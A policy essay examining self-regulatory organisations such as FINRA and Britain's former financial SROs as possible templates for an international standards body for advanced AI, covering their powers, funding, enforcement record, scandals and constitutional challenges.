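# Self-regulatory organisations as models for international standards bodies for advanced AI

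## What a self-regulatory organisation is

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the members of an industry, often under the oversight of a public agency. The best-known SROs regulate stockbrokers. In the United States, every brokerage firm must belong to one, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine firms or bar them from the trade. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to vet advanced AI models, and the White House was soon reviewing a similar plan (Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). By September OpenAI was working with its rivals on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to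 create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The template is American, but the models are sold almost everywhere, which raises the question of whether such a body could set and enforce safety standards for advanced AI in many countries.

The proposals concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, but each sets a different threshold for what it covers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The proposals differ less on which dangers to address. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, advanced cyberattacks on critical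 infrastructure, and threats from AI systems that act autonomously. He leaves job losses and copyright to others. He wants rules to apply before a model's release because some of these harms are irreversible and a lawsuit after a catastrophe could not undo them.

### Four arrangements that share a name

In *Self-Regulation in Securities Markets*, a World Bank working paper, Carson (2011) notes that self-regulation has no generally accepted definition, and defines it as regulation by a private institution that sets and enforces rules and monitors compliance. That definition excludes much of what people call self-regulation, so four arrangements need to be distinguished.

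The loosest form is the voluntary industry code, in which a trade association publishes good practice that its members choose whether to follow. Carson says that such guidance is not, strictly speaking, regulation. The AI industry already has a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading developers coordinate how they handle risk. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major American lab except xAI belonged to it, but it had no statutory authority, no power to make anyone join and no government oversight.

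An unsupervised SRO has binding rules and can punish its members, but no public agency approves or overturns its actions. Thomas's example is the body that American nuclear operators set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. Although no agency supervises this body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission independently and closely supervises the operators themselves.

In a supervised SRO, such as FINRA, a public agency (the supervisor) must approve the rules and penalties or can overturn them. Some people would reserve the term SRO for this case. Carson notes that the International Council of Securities Associations includes active government supervision in its description of an SRO. Carson also says the supervisor should not run the SRO's daily business unless the SRO has failed.

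The last arrangement is a network of public regulators, such as the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). It is not a form of self-regulation, because its members are part of government. In IOSCO, national securities regulators agree on principles, and each applies them at home using the powers its own law provides. The arrangement belongs on the list because an international AI body could easily turn out to be such a network, even if it is called something else.

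The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* describes how American dealers in securities traded outside the exchanges went from a voluntary code to a supervised SRO in five years. The crash of 1929 had wrecked the dealers' reputation, so in 1933 they formed a committee that issued best practices, and in 1936 they replaced it with a voluntary national association. Experience with both groups convinced the SEC and leading investment bankers that an association needed official legal status to be effective, and Congress provided that status in the Maloney Act of 1938.

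An SRO's power over its members can come from statute, from a contract that each member signs, or from both. Membership can be legally optional but unavoidable in practice. No law obliges Japanese securities firms to join the Japan Securities Dealers Association, yet Carson reports that all of them have. Whether membership is compulsory in practice depends on whether a firm can stay in business without it. Most of the serious AI proposals rely on a market-access condition, which is a rule that only those who meet a standard may sell or operate in a market.

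### Three jobs, which different bodies can hold

An SRO with full powers writes standards, checks whether members meet them, and punishes those who don't. The checking, whether by test, audit or inspection, is called conformity assessment. One body need not do all three. Carson describes SROs that only supervise compliance with rules a public regulator has written. In Britain, when he was writing, the public regulator set high-level rules and trade associations offered guidance on how to satisfy them. American stock exchanges hire FINRA to do most of their regulatory work, but the SEC still holds the exchanges responsible for any failure.

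AI proposals divide the work in other ways. Under SB-813, a Californian bill that Thomas discusses, a government commission would set standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. A developer that passed could gain some protection from liability. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also divide the funding, so that industry money pays for shared testing equipment but none from AI companies pays for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested".

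This division matters a great deal for an international body because some of the three jobs are harder to do across borders than others. A technical standard can be shared across borders as a document. Checking compliance requires access to the model and the firm's records. Punishment requires either a contract that the firm has signed or a state willing to act, and an SRO can normally discipline only its own members, not developers that never joined.

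### The usual arguments for and against

The oldest argument for SROs is about knowledge and cost. According to the SEC, Congress chose self-regulation for the securities trade because federal policing of its inner workings seemed prohibitively expensive, trading practices were complex enough to need people close to them, and a private body could demand ethical conduct beyond what federal rules required. Thomas thinks AI poses much the same problems. The details a regulator would need about training data or safety evaluations are either trade secrets or known only to insiders, whom government salaries don't attract. An SRO could borrow staff from the labs and pay market wages out of members' fees. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that, with such fees, the testing budget would not depend on annual votes in Congress.

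Self-regulatory organisations can also change their rules faster than legislatures can. Thomas points out that a full revision of a FINRA rule often takes a few months, including public comment, and that minor changes take effect immediately, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. This speed matters for AI because a testing rule written for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

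The strongest argument for an SRO in AI is that it holds rivals to the same rules. A lab that spends longer on testing releases later and loses customers to a lab that doesn't. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping a safety guarantee in early 2026: it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every lab must run the same tests, none falls behind the others by running them. A statute can also protect rivals who agree on safety rules from prosecution under antitrust law. All of this depends on every serious competitor being a member, which Congress could require of American firms but no one has the power to require worldwide.

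However, an SRO can be captured, meaning that it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. A study sponsored between 1961 and 1963 by the SEC, which supervises SROs in American finance, concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their member firms and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant SEC oversight. Financial dependence on members is one cause of capture. In 2003 a single member supplied about 47% of the transaction charges of one American exchange, the NSX, and the SEC worried that an SRO in that position would go easy on that member. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy draw a parallel with the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the issuers they rated and whose credibility collapsed in 2008.

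An AI body would be more exposed to this than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen. He sees the small number as an advantage, since the public and the supervisor can watch a dozen labs closely and a fraudster can't hide among so few. He seems right that this would help with detection, but a body that depends on twelve rich, politically connected members for its funding will find it very hard to suspend one of them. Thomas recognises this problem and proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers, and a supervisor willing to step in. These measures mostly bring in people from outside the industry, so the case for an AI SRO depends on how good its supervisor is.

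Critics also fear that incumbents will write rules to keep newcomers out. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that SROs could be one piece of AI regulation but warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established firms and their investors. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance is no real barrier by comparison. That argument holds as long as the rules apply only to firms of that size, but it fails if the threshold falls or capable models become cheap to build.

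The remaining objection is weak accountability. An SRO answers to its members, to the government through its supervisor, and to the public only through the government. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would prefer that Congress create a new expert agency. In finance, many governments chose public regulators over SROs. Carson reports that by 2011 self-regulation played only a minor part in European securities markets, though it remained strong in North America. One of his explanations bears directly on an international AI body. Exchanges and dealers' associations had a local focus while the large dealers traded globally, and as markets spread across borders, governments gave more power to public regulators, which they measured against international standards.

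### When a member gains by obeying

Whether members will obey such a body is a separate matter from whether it is a good idea, and a rough condition helps in comparing cases. A member gains by obeying when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, and L is what the punishment costs the member. This is a simplification of the economics of deterrence, which goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere.

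Suppose a lab would lose $20 million by obeying a rule, with $5 million spent on tests and $15 million in business lost to a rival that releases first. The regulator catches and punishes one breach in ten, and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty is therefore $10 million, so the lab does better by skipping the tests. The regulator could fix this by catching more than one breach in five or by raising the fine above $200 million. It could also bind the rival to the same rule, which would prevent the lost business and cut the cost of obeying to $5million, so the original fine would be enough. If the punishment were exclusion from a market worth $2 billion to the lab, a detection rate just over 1% would be enough even if obeying still cost $20 million.

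The condition treats doubling p as equivalent to doubling L. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. If they are right, large but rare fines will deter less than the condition predicts. The condition also leaves out conscience, and it includes reputation only if reputational harm is counted in L. L is limited too, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, which is why Thomas expects labs to discount the threat of being sued over a catastrophe. A member of a voluntary body can resign, so the most it can lose is the value of its membership.

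For AI, the difficulty may be p, the probability of detecting a breach. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate stops being valid if the system later changes. If inspectors cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, p is close to zero for the breaches that matter most, and no realistic fine can make up for that.

### Three tests of legitimacy

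A cartel can meet the compliance condition because it punishes members who don't obey, but that doesn't give it a right to govern. Political scientists who study the European Union have developed three tests for whether an organisation has that right. Fritz Scharpf set out two of them in 1999, and Schmidt (2010) argued for a third in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. Schmidt and Wood (2019) define all three in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a voice and whether those in charge respond to it. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether decision-makers answer for what they do and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open. Output legitimacy depends on results.

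Scharpf's two tests can offset each other, so good results can make up for a lack of participation, and public consent can make up for poor results. But Schmidt and Wood hold that a fair and open process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, while a bad process can discredit good results and public participation.

A financial self-regulator can point to its results to some extent, because fraud and insolvency eventually show up in the accounts. A body meant to prevent AI catastrophes has less to show, because its successes are events that do not happen. Schmidt and Wood consider procedure indispensable where results are hard to judge in the short term, as an AI body's would be for years. Giving affected people a voice is a harder test for an industry body, especially abroad. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded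 American body as the arbiter of international standards. They also doubt that the public anywhere would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

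## FINRA: how a private body regulates American brokers

FINRA, the template for most American AI proposals, is a private, not-for-profit company formed under Delaware law. The government neither funds it nor chooses its leaders, according to *Eric Smith v. SEC* (2026), a Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruling on one of FINRA's disciplinary cases. FINRA's power rests on a law that requires brokers to join it and on supervision by the SEC, which can overrule it. Congress took 45 years to put both in place.

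### How Congress built the system

New York's brokers began making rules for one another in 1792 and did so without federal oversight until 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required stock exchanges to register with it, but the exchanges continued to discipline their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 similarly let dealers who traded outside the exchanges form an association, register it with the SEC and police themselves. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role in self-regulation to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped nobody would have to use. According to the Sixth Circuit, the only such association that has ever existed is the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), formed in 1939.

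At first dealers did not have to join the NASD, but the Maloney Act gave them a strong commercial reason to do so by letting members refuse outsiders the wholesale prices they gave one another. From the 1960s the SEC directly regulated the brokers who stayed out, which took up staff it wanted for other work. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join.

The SEC's control over SRO rules also came late. Before 1975, it could block a new NASD rule but had less say over the exchanges' rules. After a paperwork crisis in the late 1960s ruined many brokerage firms, Congress concluded that the industry needed closer supervision. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 required every SRO to get SEC approval for almost any rule change and let the SEC rewrite an SRO's rules on its own initiative. If an SRO fails in its duties, the SEC can remove its officers or revoke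 its registration.

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The merger freed large firms from having to answer to two sets of examiners.

### Members, board and money

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and their 630,000 registered staff (FINRA, *2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). The industry is consolidating. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of member firms fell from 3,394 to 3,184 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), while the number of registered representatives rose by 5% (FINRA, 2026).

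FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for members of the public and one for the chief executive. FINRA's published rules bar public governors from having a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or an SRO. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) divides those seats by firm size, with three for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones. Without that division, the largest firms might win all seven. The public governors are not typical investors. Two of those serving in 2026, Stephen Luparello and Erik Sirri, had previously run the SEC division responsible for trading and markets.

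Members also have influence below the board. They sit on the committees that advise on new rules, and their representatives can serve as judges in some disciplinary cases. Their involvement can be seen as providing the expertise that justifies self-regulation, or as allowing the industry to capture its regulator.

FINRA plans to spend $1.224 billion on operations in 2026 and expects operating revenue of $1.623 billion, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). About two-thirds of that revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. Another quarter comes from fees for specific services, such as qualification exams, and most of the rest comes from exchanges that hire FINRA to regulate for them.

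FINRA budgets for no income from fines. It may spend fine money on only four purposes, including better technology and investor education, and FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* accounts for the spending. These limits remove the temptation to fine firms for revenue. But FINRA still has a reason to be lenient, because it earns more when its members do. In 2025 it imposed $74.2 million in fines, while its board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms after busy markets brought in more fees than expected.

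FINRA has some protection against a member that threatens to withhold money, because it aims to hold reserves worth at least a year's spending. Those reserves came originally from the sale of Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD once owned. A new SRO for AI would have no such asset to sell.

### A rule on its way to approval

A FINRA rule usually starts with staff, who consult member committees and then take a proposal to the board. FINRA (2026) reported that the board approved four proposals at a single meeting in June 2026. For an important rule, FINRA often publishes a draft and invites comments before sending it to the SEC. The SEC then publishes the proposal in the government's official journal, which gives the public a second chance to comment. The SEC must approve the proposal, reject it or open formal proceedings to study it further, and it must reach a decision within 240 days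 of publication.

Rule 4111 went through all of these steps. It applies to brokerage firms with far worse disciplinary histories than other firms of their size. FINRA can make such a firm deposit cash or securities in an account that the firm cannot draw on without FINRA's consent. The deposit gives the firm a reason to behave better and may leave some money for customers who later win claims against the firm.

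FINRA published the draft rule in May 2019 and filed its proposal with the SEC in November 2020. It amended the text during the SEC's review. The SEC approved the rule in July 2021, shortly before its legal deadline, and the rule took effect in January 2022.

Rule 4111 took 26 months to go from draft to approval. FINRA had the proposal for the first 18 months and the SEC reviewed it for about eight, so the process would have been slow even without the SEC. Thomas's estimate of a few months for a full revision may hold for routine changes, but Rule 4111 threatened some members' businesses.

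### A disciplinary case from examination to appeal

To find misconduct, FINRA carried out 970 scheduled examinations of member firms in 2025, choosing firms by risk and reaching fewer than a third of them. It also conducted more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for a specific cause and reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints. Its computers search an average of 885 billion market events a day, such as orders and trades, for signs of manipulation. All of this depends on brokers leaving records that FINRA can read and compare.

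A scheduled examination and investor complaints led FINRA to Eric Smith. In 1998 Smith had founded a consulting company in Michigan, which wholly owned a small brokerage firm that belonged to FINRA. He never registered with FINRA himself, saying he didn't manage the brokerage's securities business. But between 2010 and 2015 he directed its staff to sell his company's bonds in three offerings. The documents for the last offering contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances. Smith personally raised $130,000 from four investors.

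FINRA's enforcement department filed a complaint. FINRA hears such cases itself, usually with a panel of one of its own hearing officers and two people from the industry. FINRA ruled against Smith on every count, ordered him to pay back the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm.

A person or firm that loses a hearing can appeal within FINRA to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members. They can then appeal to the SEC, which can affirm, change or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal court of appeals. The U.S. District Court's decision in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), which concerned another broker, describes these last two steps and the rule that an appeal to the SEC doesn't automatically suspend FINRA's proceedings.

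The SEC upheld Smith's penalties in August 2024. Smith then argued in the Sixth Circuit that a private body had no authority over someone who had never joined it. The court disagreed in March 2026 because Congress had given FINRA power over anyone associated with a member firm, and the statute defines that to include a person who controls the firm directly or indirectly. Smith controlled the brokerage through its parent company and hired and fired its staff. The court issued an amended opinion in June 2026 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026), about eleven years after the conduct ended.

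This reach matters in any industry where a parent company could put its regulated work in a subsidiary and then deny responsibility for it. Smith had never joined FINRA, which could discipline him only because a statute gave it the power to.

### Why expulsion is the strongest penalty

FINRA can impose a fine, but it can't go to federal court to collect one. If a broker refuses to pay, the SEC has to sue. FINRA seldom needs the SEC's help with firms that want to stay in business, because it can suspend or expel a member that doesn't pay.

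Expulsion is serious because a firm must be registered with FINRA to do securities business with the investing public, and it has no rival association to join. In the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L, expulsion raises L from the size of a fine to the value of the whole brokerage business.

FINRA rarely uses this penalty against firms. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and those for 2025 from its annual report. The earlier figures include cases that FINRA handled for stock exchanges, so small changes between 2024 and 2025 may mean little.

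| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Individuals barred | Individuals suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

In six years FINRA expelled 20 firms, about one in a thousand members a year, and barred almost 1,300 people. Individuals are easier to remove because a large firm that loses one broker can still serve its customers, whereas expelling the firm would leave millions of customers looking for a new one. The firms FINRA does expel tend to be small. In 2026 it expelled Reid & Rudiger LLC and barred the firm's two founders for trading excessively in customers' accounts, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

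FINRA fines large firms rather than expelling them. A $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the 2025 total, as InvestmentNews reported in *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The fine was less than 1% of the nearly $3 billion in revenue that Robinhood's parent company had taken in the year before. For an AI body, whose few members would nearly all be large, suspending one model from sale would be a more credible threat than expelling the company that made it.

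FINRA also brought fewer disciplinary cases in 2025, 431 compared with 552 the year before, according to a law firm's count in the same InvestmentNews article. Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers behind the count, attributed the fall partly to a rising stock market and a smaller number of brokers, and partly to FINRA's efforts to settle problems with firms before they become cases. FINRA warns that counts of formal actions leave out the matters it resolves informally. The fall could reflect better compliance or a softer regulator, and we can't tell which from the number of cases alone.

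Small firms complain instead that FINRA picks on them. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* reports that a FINRA spokesperson denied a claim that formal actions against small firms had risen by 90% between 2020 and 2025, and described the increase as "far more modest". If small firms do bear more of the enforcement, the three board seats reserved for them have not prevented it.

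### What the regulators missed

The NASD's worst failure concerned prices on its own market, Nasdaq. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks with 100 similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. For 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8.

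By avoiding odd eighths the dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents a share or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would pay at least $250 in that gap instead of $125. Competition should have led some dealer to quote a better price, so the pattern suggested that the dealers had an understanding. Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and dealers in several of the largest stocks began to use odd eighths almost immediately. The gap in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*

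In 1996 the Justice Department brought a civil antitrust case against 24 dealers, who settled. Investors recovered about $1 billion in a separate suit. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules against the dealers and for giving them too much influence over its regulatory work. This was a clear case of regulatory capture, and outsiders had exposed it using price data.

The reforms were mostly structural. The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It later sold Nasdaq. Britain instead replaced its financial self-regulators with a public agency.

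Bernard Madoff's fraud exposed a weakness that an independent board could not fix. Madoff had once chaired Nasdaq, and his brokerage firm belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA. In December 2008 he admitted that his investment-advisory business was a Ponzi scheme that paid older clients with newer clients' money. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

FINRA and the NASD had examined the brokerage firm repeatedly. FINRA argued in its defence that the fraud took place in the advisory business, which the law put under the SEC and outside FINRA's authority. In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board reviewed the matter and acknowledged this limit, but it also found that examiners had come across facts that deserved further questions.

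The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of which checked with an independent party whether his trades were real. FINRA responded by setting up an office to detect fraud and another for whistleblowers, and the SEC overhauled the way it handled tips. Bills to put investment advisers under an SRO came before Congress in 2012 and failed.

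Supervision is supposed to catch what the SRO misses. In Madoff's case, the SRO looked only at what fell within its remit, and the supervisor did its own job badly. A similar gap could open in AI if an SRO checked only the models that a developer sold, while the developer used more dangerous ones internally.

Those two scandals are little evidence of how often brokers break the rules. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) measured this across the whole profession. The study used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to trace the careers of about 1.2 million financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. Its measure of misconduct included disclosures such as customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory penalties and criminal convictions, but excluded pending and unsuccessful complaints.

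About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. More than a third of those with a record had offended more than once. An adviser with past misconduct was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence. About half of the offenders lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new work in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with bad records. Roughly 70% of offenders were therefore still working in the industry a year later.

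The study is a limited test of self-regulation. The 7% may include innocent advisers, because some firms settle weak complaints when that is cheaper than fighting them, and it leaves out misconduct that no customer noticed. The study also doesn't compare FINRA with a public agency that did the same job in another country or period, so it cannot show that an agency would have done better. Still, it is hard to see why FINRA let so many repeat offenders stay when it had their records and the power to remove them.

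Two FINRA economists, Qureshi and Sokobin (2015), found in *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* that the riskiest fifth of brokers accounted for more than half of the cases of harm to investors, and that past disclosures helped to predict which brokers these would be. Rule 4111 was part of FINRA's response. It applies to firms that employ many such brokers and does not ban the brokers themselves. It came into force more than six years after the study was published.

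### The private nondelegation doctrine

FINRA also faces a legal challenge to its existence under the private nondelegation doctrine, an American constitutional rule that a private body may exercise regulatory power only if a public agency controls it. The Supreme Court defined the rule's limits in two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which producers proposed prices and a public commission decided whether to approve them.

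FINRA's rules fit the second case fairly well, because the SEC approves them before they take effect. Its penalties are harder to defend, because FINRA investigates, prosecutes and judges a case before the SEC reviews it. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, challenged this arrangement.

In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion, as Financial Planning recounts in *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, which put the expulsion on hold but left in force an order to stop the conduct in question. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying that order and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough supervision or a part of the government whose officers had to be appointed under the Constitution's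 Appointments Clause.

On 22 November 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion in the fast proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to seek review had run out. The three judges agreed on this point, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that expulsion differed from other penalties because it would have forced Alpine to close its securities business, and a later SEC decision in Alpine's favour could not have undone the damage.

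Two of the judges refused to stop the rest of the proceeding, but the third, Judge Walker, would have stopped all of it. The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that Alpine was likely to win on expulsion. It left open whether FINRA may investigate and prosecute at all, and whether its officers need government appointments. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) treats Alpine's main constitutional challenges as undecided.

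The ruling weakens FINRA's strongest penalty by delaying it. A firm that FINRA wants to expel in a fast proceeding can now stay in business while the SEC considers the case, which is when its customers may most need protection. A supervisor that could decide in days would avoid most of this problem, but the SEC is often much slower. Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA fined and barred for life, waited 11 years for the SEC to cut his penalty to $73,500 and lift the ban, according to his lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation (*Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*).

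Later rulings on FINRA point in different directions. In March 2026 the district court in Black's case wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design", but it dismissed his suit because the SEC had already finished with the matter. His lawyers said they would appeal to the Fourth Circuit. A month later Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, dismissed Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA is private and remains subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She also ruled that Alpine would have to take its claim to a jury trial directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine plans to appeal.

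FINRA told the court in Smith's case that it acts only as a subordinate aid to the SEC. Smith accepted the concession and dropped his nondelegation argument, which an appeals court might otherwise have decided. Brokers now raise the constitutional objection in ordinary disciplinary cases too. In *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), a FINRA hearing officer rejected it in a case about a failure to supervise a firm's cash-management business.

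The appeals courts have disagreed most clearly over horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC more control, and in 2024 the court accepted the Authority's rule-making power but rejected its enforcement powers. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the law.

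The Supreme Court asked all three courts to reconsider after its 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone and internet subsidy. When the Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law again in December 2025, it explained that the subsidy arrangement was lawful because the commission kept the final decision. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the racing authority also "lacks the final say" over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

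The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in June 2026. It again accepted the racing authority's rule-making and rejected its enforcement, as Thornton (2026) reported in *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*. The authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions, and the FTC reviews its enforcement only afterwards. According to The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA*, the court called this "a radical delegation".

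The Sixth Circuit considers it enough that a public agency can eventually reverse a private body's penalty, while the Fifth Circuit requires public control before the body acts against someone. A strict version of the Fifth Circuit's view would threaten FINRA, though FINRA has better defences than the racing authority. It can't go to court to enforce its penalties without the SEC, and the SEC can take over its enforcement work or revoke its registration. A petition on the racing law reached the Supreme Court in May 2026, and FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) still described the courts as split that July. An American AI body with FINRA's powers would face the same objection.

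The safest way for an SRO to satisfy the doctrine is to give its supervisor more control. In June 2026, however, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. According to Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026), the ruling covers all commissions that exercise executive power, with a possible exception for the Federal Reserve. If that is right, it also covers the SEC, and any power an SRO hands to its supervisor to satisfy the courts would pass to officials whom the president can fire at will.

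## Britain's financial self-regulators and why they were replaced

Between 1986 and 2001 Britain also had industry bodies policing investment firms under a supervisor. Britain then abolished them, while the United States kept its own. British politicians blamed self-regulation, but there were also many SROs, and their supervisor had few powers it could realistically use.

### A private supervisor above private regulators

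Until the 1980s, the City of London's markets ran largely on the consent of the firms that used them. According to Taylor's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Stock Exchange wrote its own rules and the Bank of England kept order informally. After a series of investment scandals, the government asked Jim Gower, a law professor, to review investor protection. Gower had long wanted a British version of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but he judged that the City would never accept one, so he proposed a set of self-regulatory organisations under light government oversight.

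The *Financial Services Act 1986* went further than Gower. Investment firms now needed authorisation, and most got it by joining an SRO. The Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company that exercised powers transferred from the Department of Trade, supervised the SROs. Estates Gazette's *What is the effect of the Financial Services Act 1986* explains that the SIB charged a levy on the SROs and on professional bodies. The SROs charged their members, so the industry paid for both its regulators and their supervisor.

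Each SRO covered a different line of business. Brazier's *Regulatory hierarchy* lists five, and Good Returns' *Registration the UK experience* describes how a third SRO replaced two of them.

| SRO | Firms it regulated | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Futures Authority (SFA) | Stockbrokers, futures brokers and corporate finance firms | Lasted until 2001 |
| Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO) | Fund managers | Lasted until 2001 |
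| Life Assurance and Unit Trust Regulatory Organisation (LAUTRO) | Companies marketing life insurance and unit trusts | Gave way to the PIA in 1994 |
| Financial Intermediaries, Managers and Brokers Regulatory Association (FIMBRA) | Independent financial advisers | Gave way to the PIA in 1994 |
| Personal Investment Authority (PIA) | Firms selling investments to the public | Lasted until 2001 |

An SRO could fine or expel its members, and an expelled firm needed authorisation from elsewhere to stay in business. The SIB had much less control over the SROs. It could withdraw recognition from an SRO, but that would have left all the SRO's members without authorisation.

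### The mis-selling of personal pensions

In the mid-1980s the Conservative government introduced personal pensions as an alternative to company schemes. Insurers sold about eight million between 1988 and 1995. Personal pensions suited people with no company scheme, but many buyers left good ones. A public employee who left a scheme with inflation protection usually gave up that protection and the employer's contributions for an uncertain investment return. Some insurers paid their salespeople only by commission, so a salesperson who advised a customer to stay in a company scheme earned nothing for that advice.

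LAUTRO regulated the insurers' sales forces and FIMBRA regulated independent advisers. Both worked under rules requiring advisers to recommend suitable products. Some MPs later complained that regulators were applying new rules to old sales. But Patricia Hewitt, the Treasury minister responsible, told the Commons that firms had broken rules in force at the time of the sales and that many advisers had not kept the records those rules required (Hansard 1998).

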